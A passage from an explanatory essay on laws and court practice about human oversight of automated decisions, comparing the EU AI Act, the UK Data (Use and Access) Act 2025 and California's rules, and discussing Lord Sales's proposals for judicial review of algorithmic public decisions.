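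They also object to the word "loop". In robotics, where the phrase comes from, sensors send data to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a human can join that circuit. A loan decision usually travels in only one direction. They are right, but dropping the metaphor would achieve little, because a company could call the same click "expert review". Their more useful practical advice is to ask, whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, what effect that person has and what the evidence for it is.

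### Who counts as a real decision-maker?

Several legislators have tried to prevent token involvement by specifying what the human must do. European data-protection authorities gave an early definition in their 2018 guidance on Article 22, which said that oversight should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. More recent laws differ in what they require and of whom.

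| Law | Who has to comply | What it requires of the human's role |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | The design must let overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public bodies and companies | There must be "meaningful human involvement"; one has to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling |
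| California's regulations on automated decisions | Businesses above a certain size | The person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |

The Californian test has three parts and is the easiest to apply. Suppose a bank says that a loan officer makes its decisions. She fails the test if she doesn't know what the score is supposed to predict, if she approves the output without reading the application, or if her manager forbids her to depart from the score. The law then treats the software as having replaced her, and customers get a right to notice, to information about the logic and, with some exceptions, to opt out. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not cover government agencies, including those that decide benefits claims.

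An officer can pass this test without understanding why an applicant got his score. She has to know how to interpret and use the output, which she could learn from a short manual on what the score measures and how often it is wrong. That may be a reasonable standard for whether she took part in the decision, but it is too low for whether she can explain the decision.

Provisions of the British law in force since February 2026 put the word "meaningful" into the definition of a solely automated decision, so an organisation can no longer escape the rules by adding a token human. They also lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions, except for those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations that automate must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

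An office therefore has less need to pretend that a person decided, since it may openly leave the decision to software. It can still avoid these safeguards by claiming that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved, which the Act does not define precisely. The reference to profiling helps, because it directs attention to how much the decision relied on the score. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement, which could tighten or relax the definition.

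Article 14 of the AI Act avoids the incentive almost entirely, because its duties depend on what a system is for, not on whether a human takes part. Software that does only minor or preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions is exempt, but a system that profiles people never is, so a fraud score would stay covered. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

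The article is mainly about what an overseer must be *able* to do. A developer can provide a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the caseworker may still approve every file without reading it. None of the three laws sets a standard for how many wrong outputs she must catch or how many correct ones she may wrongly override, although a claimant would learn more about his protection from such a standard than from her job description.

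Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, draws on governments' use of automated systems in migration and asylum to argue that the existing categories are inadequate for public decisions. This view is reasonable because one visa application may pass through software that sorts it, an officer who reads it and a manager with a target. A definition based only on whether the final decision was automated misses the stage that mattered.

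### When a court asks for the reasons

A British claimant who thinks an official merely signed what the software recommended can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful, but normally not whether it was right. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explored how this would work in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers. The lecture is not legally binding, but it is a good guide to the arguments judges may find persuasive.

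Officials must not hand over to others a decision that the law has entrusted to them. English courts have applied this rule to a Home Secretary who rubber-stamped others' advice. They do allow officials to take advice, as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. Sales would treat software similarly. An official could lawfully use an automated system if she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. These conditions closely resemble the European guidance on Article 22, but Sales would require the official to show that she met them.

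Sales doubts that AI is currently suited to decisions that require evaluating a person, such as whether he is of good character. Where a statute gives an official discretion, he suggests that using AI may be lawful only as an aid, for instance to raise red flags for a person to examine. The fraud score works roughly this way, at least officially. He would also have courts ask whether the official considered how accurate the system is in real use, what it leaves out, and whether each factor in it has an explainable connection with the purpose of the decision. A caseworker who has only the number 87 could not explain that connection for any factor.

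English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, although statutes often require it, as fairness sometimes does. Where a duty exists, courts are wary of new reasons that officials give after someone has challenged the decision. Sales explains that even an official acting in good faith may rationalise the decision to meet the challenge, and he thinks the same concern should apply to automated systems.

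This rule guards against only one kind of rationalisation. A court can compare a caseworker's later account with the letter she wrote at the time, and reject the account if it differs. But if she made her decision when she saw the score and then searched the file for a ground, the rationalisation is already in the letter, and the court will find no difference if she repeats it later. The rule even favours this rationalisation, because a colleague who later admitted that the score had decided the matter would be offering new reasons.

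Sales is more lenient where an official gave no reasons at the time. Courts have sometimes accepted a later explanation, and he believes they should in principle be readier to do so with automated systems, which often cannot give reasons immediately without losing their speed. He adds that judges should scrutinise such explanations carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the system's result. It would probably be safer to reserve this leniency for explanations that someone can test, such as a claim about how correcting an entry would affect the result. Courts should not extend it to a fluent paragraph that an official or a language model writes months later.

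Ordinary judicial review procedure also suits these disputes badly. Claimants usually have at most three months to file a claim, and judges rarely hear witnesses or order the disclosure of documents. Courts rely on a "duty of candour", which requires the authority to volunteer the relevant facts and its reasoning, even if they damage its case. Sales proposes that in disputes about automated systems this duty should begin before a claim is filed, because otherwise the claimant cannot learn enough to make an arguable case. He would also extend time limits more readily, allow experts to be cross-examined, and protect commercially sensitive code by restricting access to it rather than keeping it out of court.

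His boldest suggestion is that, if there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the authority to explain how its system operates and what results it produces, beyond the claimant's own case. Judges already draw unfavourable conclusions when a party fails to call a witness who could explain the facts. It is reasonable to ask a benefits office to compare its scores with its decisions, because it holds thousands of both and the claimant has only one letter. The office might have to show, for example, how often caseworkers stop payments when the score is high and the evidence is weak.

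The claimant must still find those first signs of a problem, and in an opaque system they may appear only after many people have suffered the same error. Judges might then struggle with the statistics. Sales recalls a Supreme Court ruling that courts are not well equipped to measure whether a policy carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. He mentions that such questions could be referred to a commission of experts who could examine the code.

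If a court finds one automated decision unlawful, hundreds of earlier decisions may have the same fault. Sales hopes that judges will find ways to do justice to the claimant without forcing an authority to scrap an expensive system that generally works, and will give it time to put things right. That is sensible for an office with a repairable model. But people whose payments have already been stopped must wait for the office to reopen their files, and most of them will not know that a score affected the decision.
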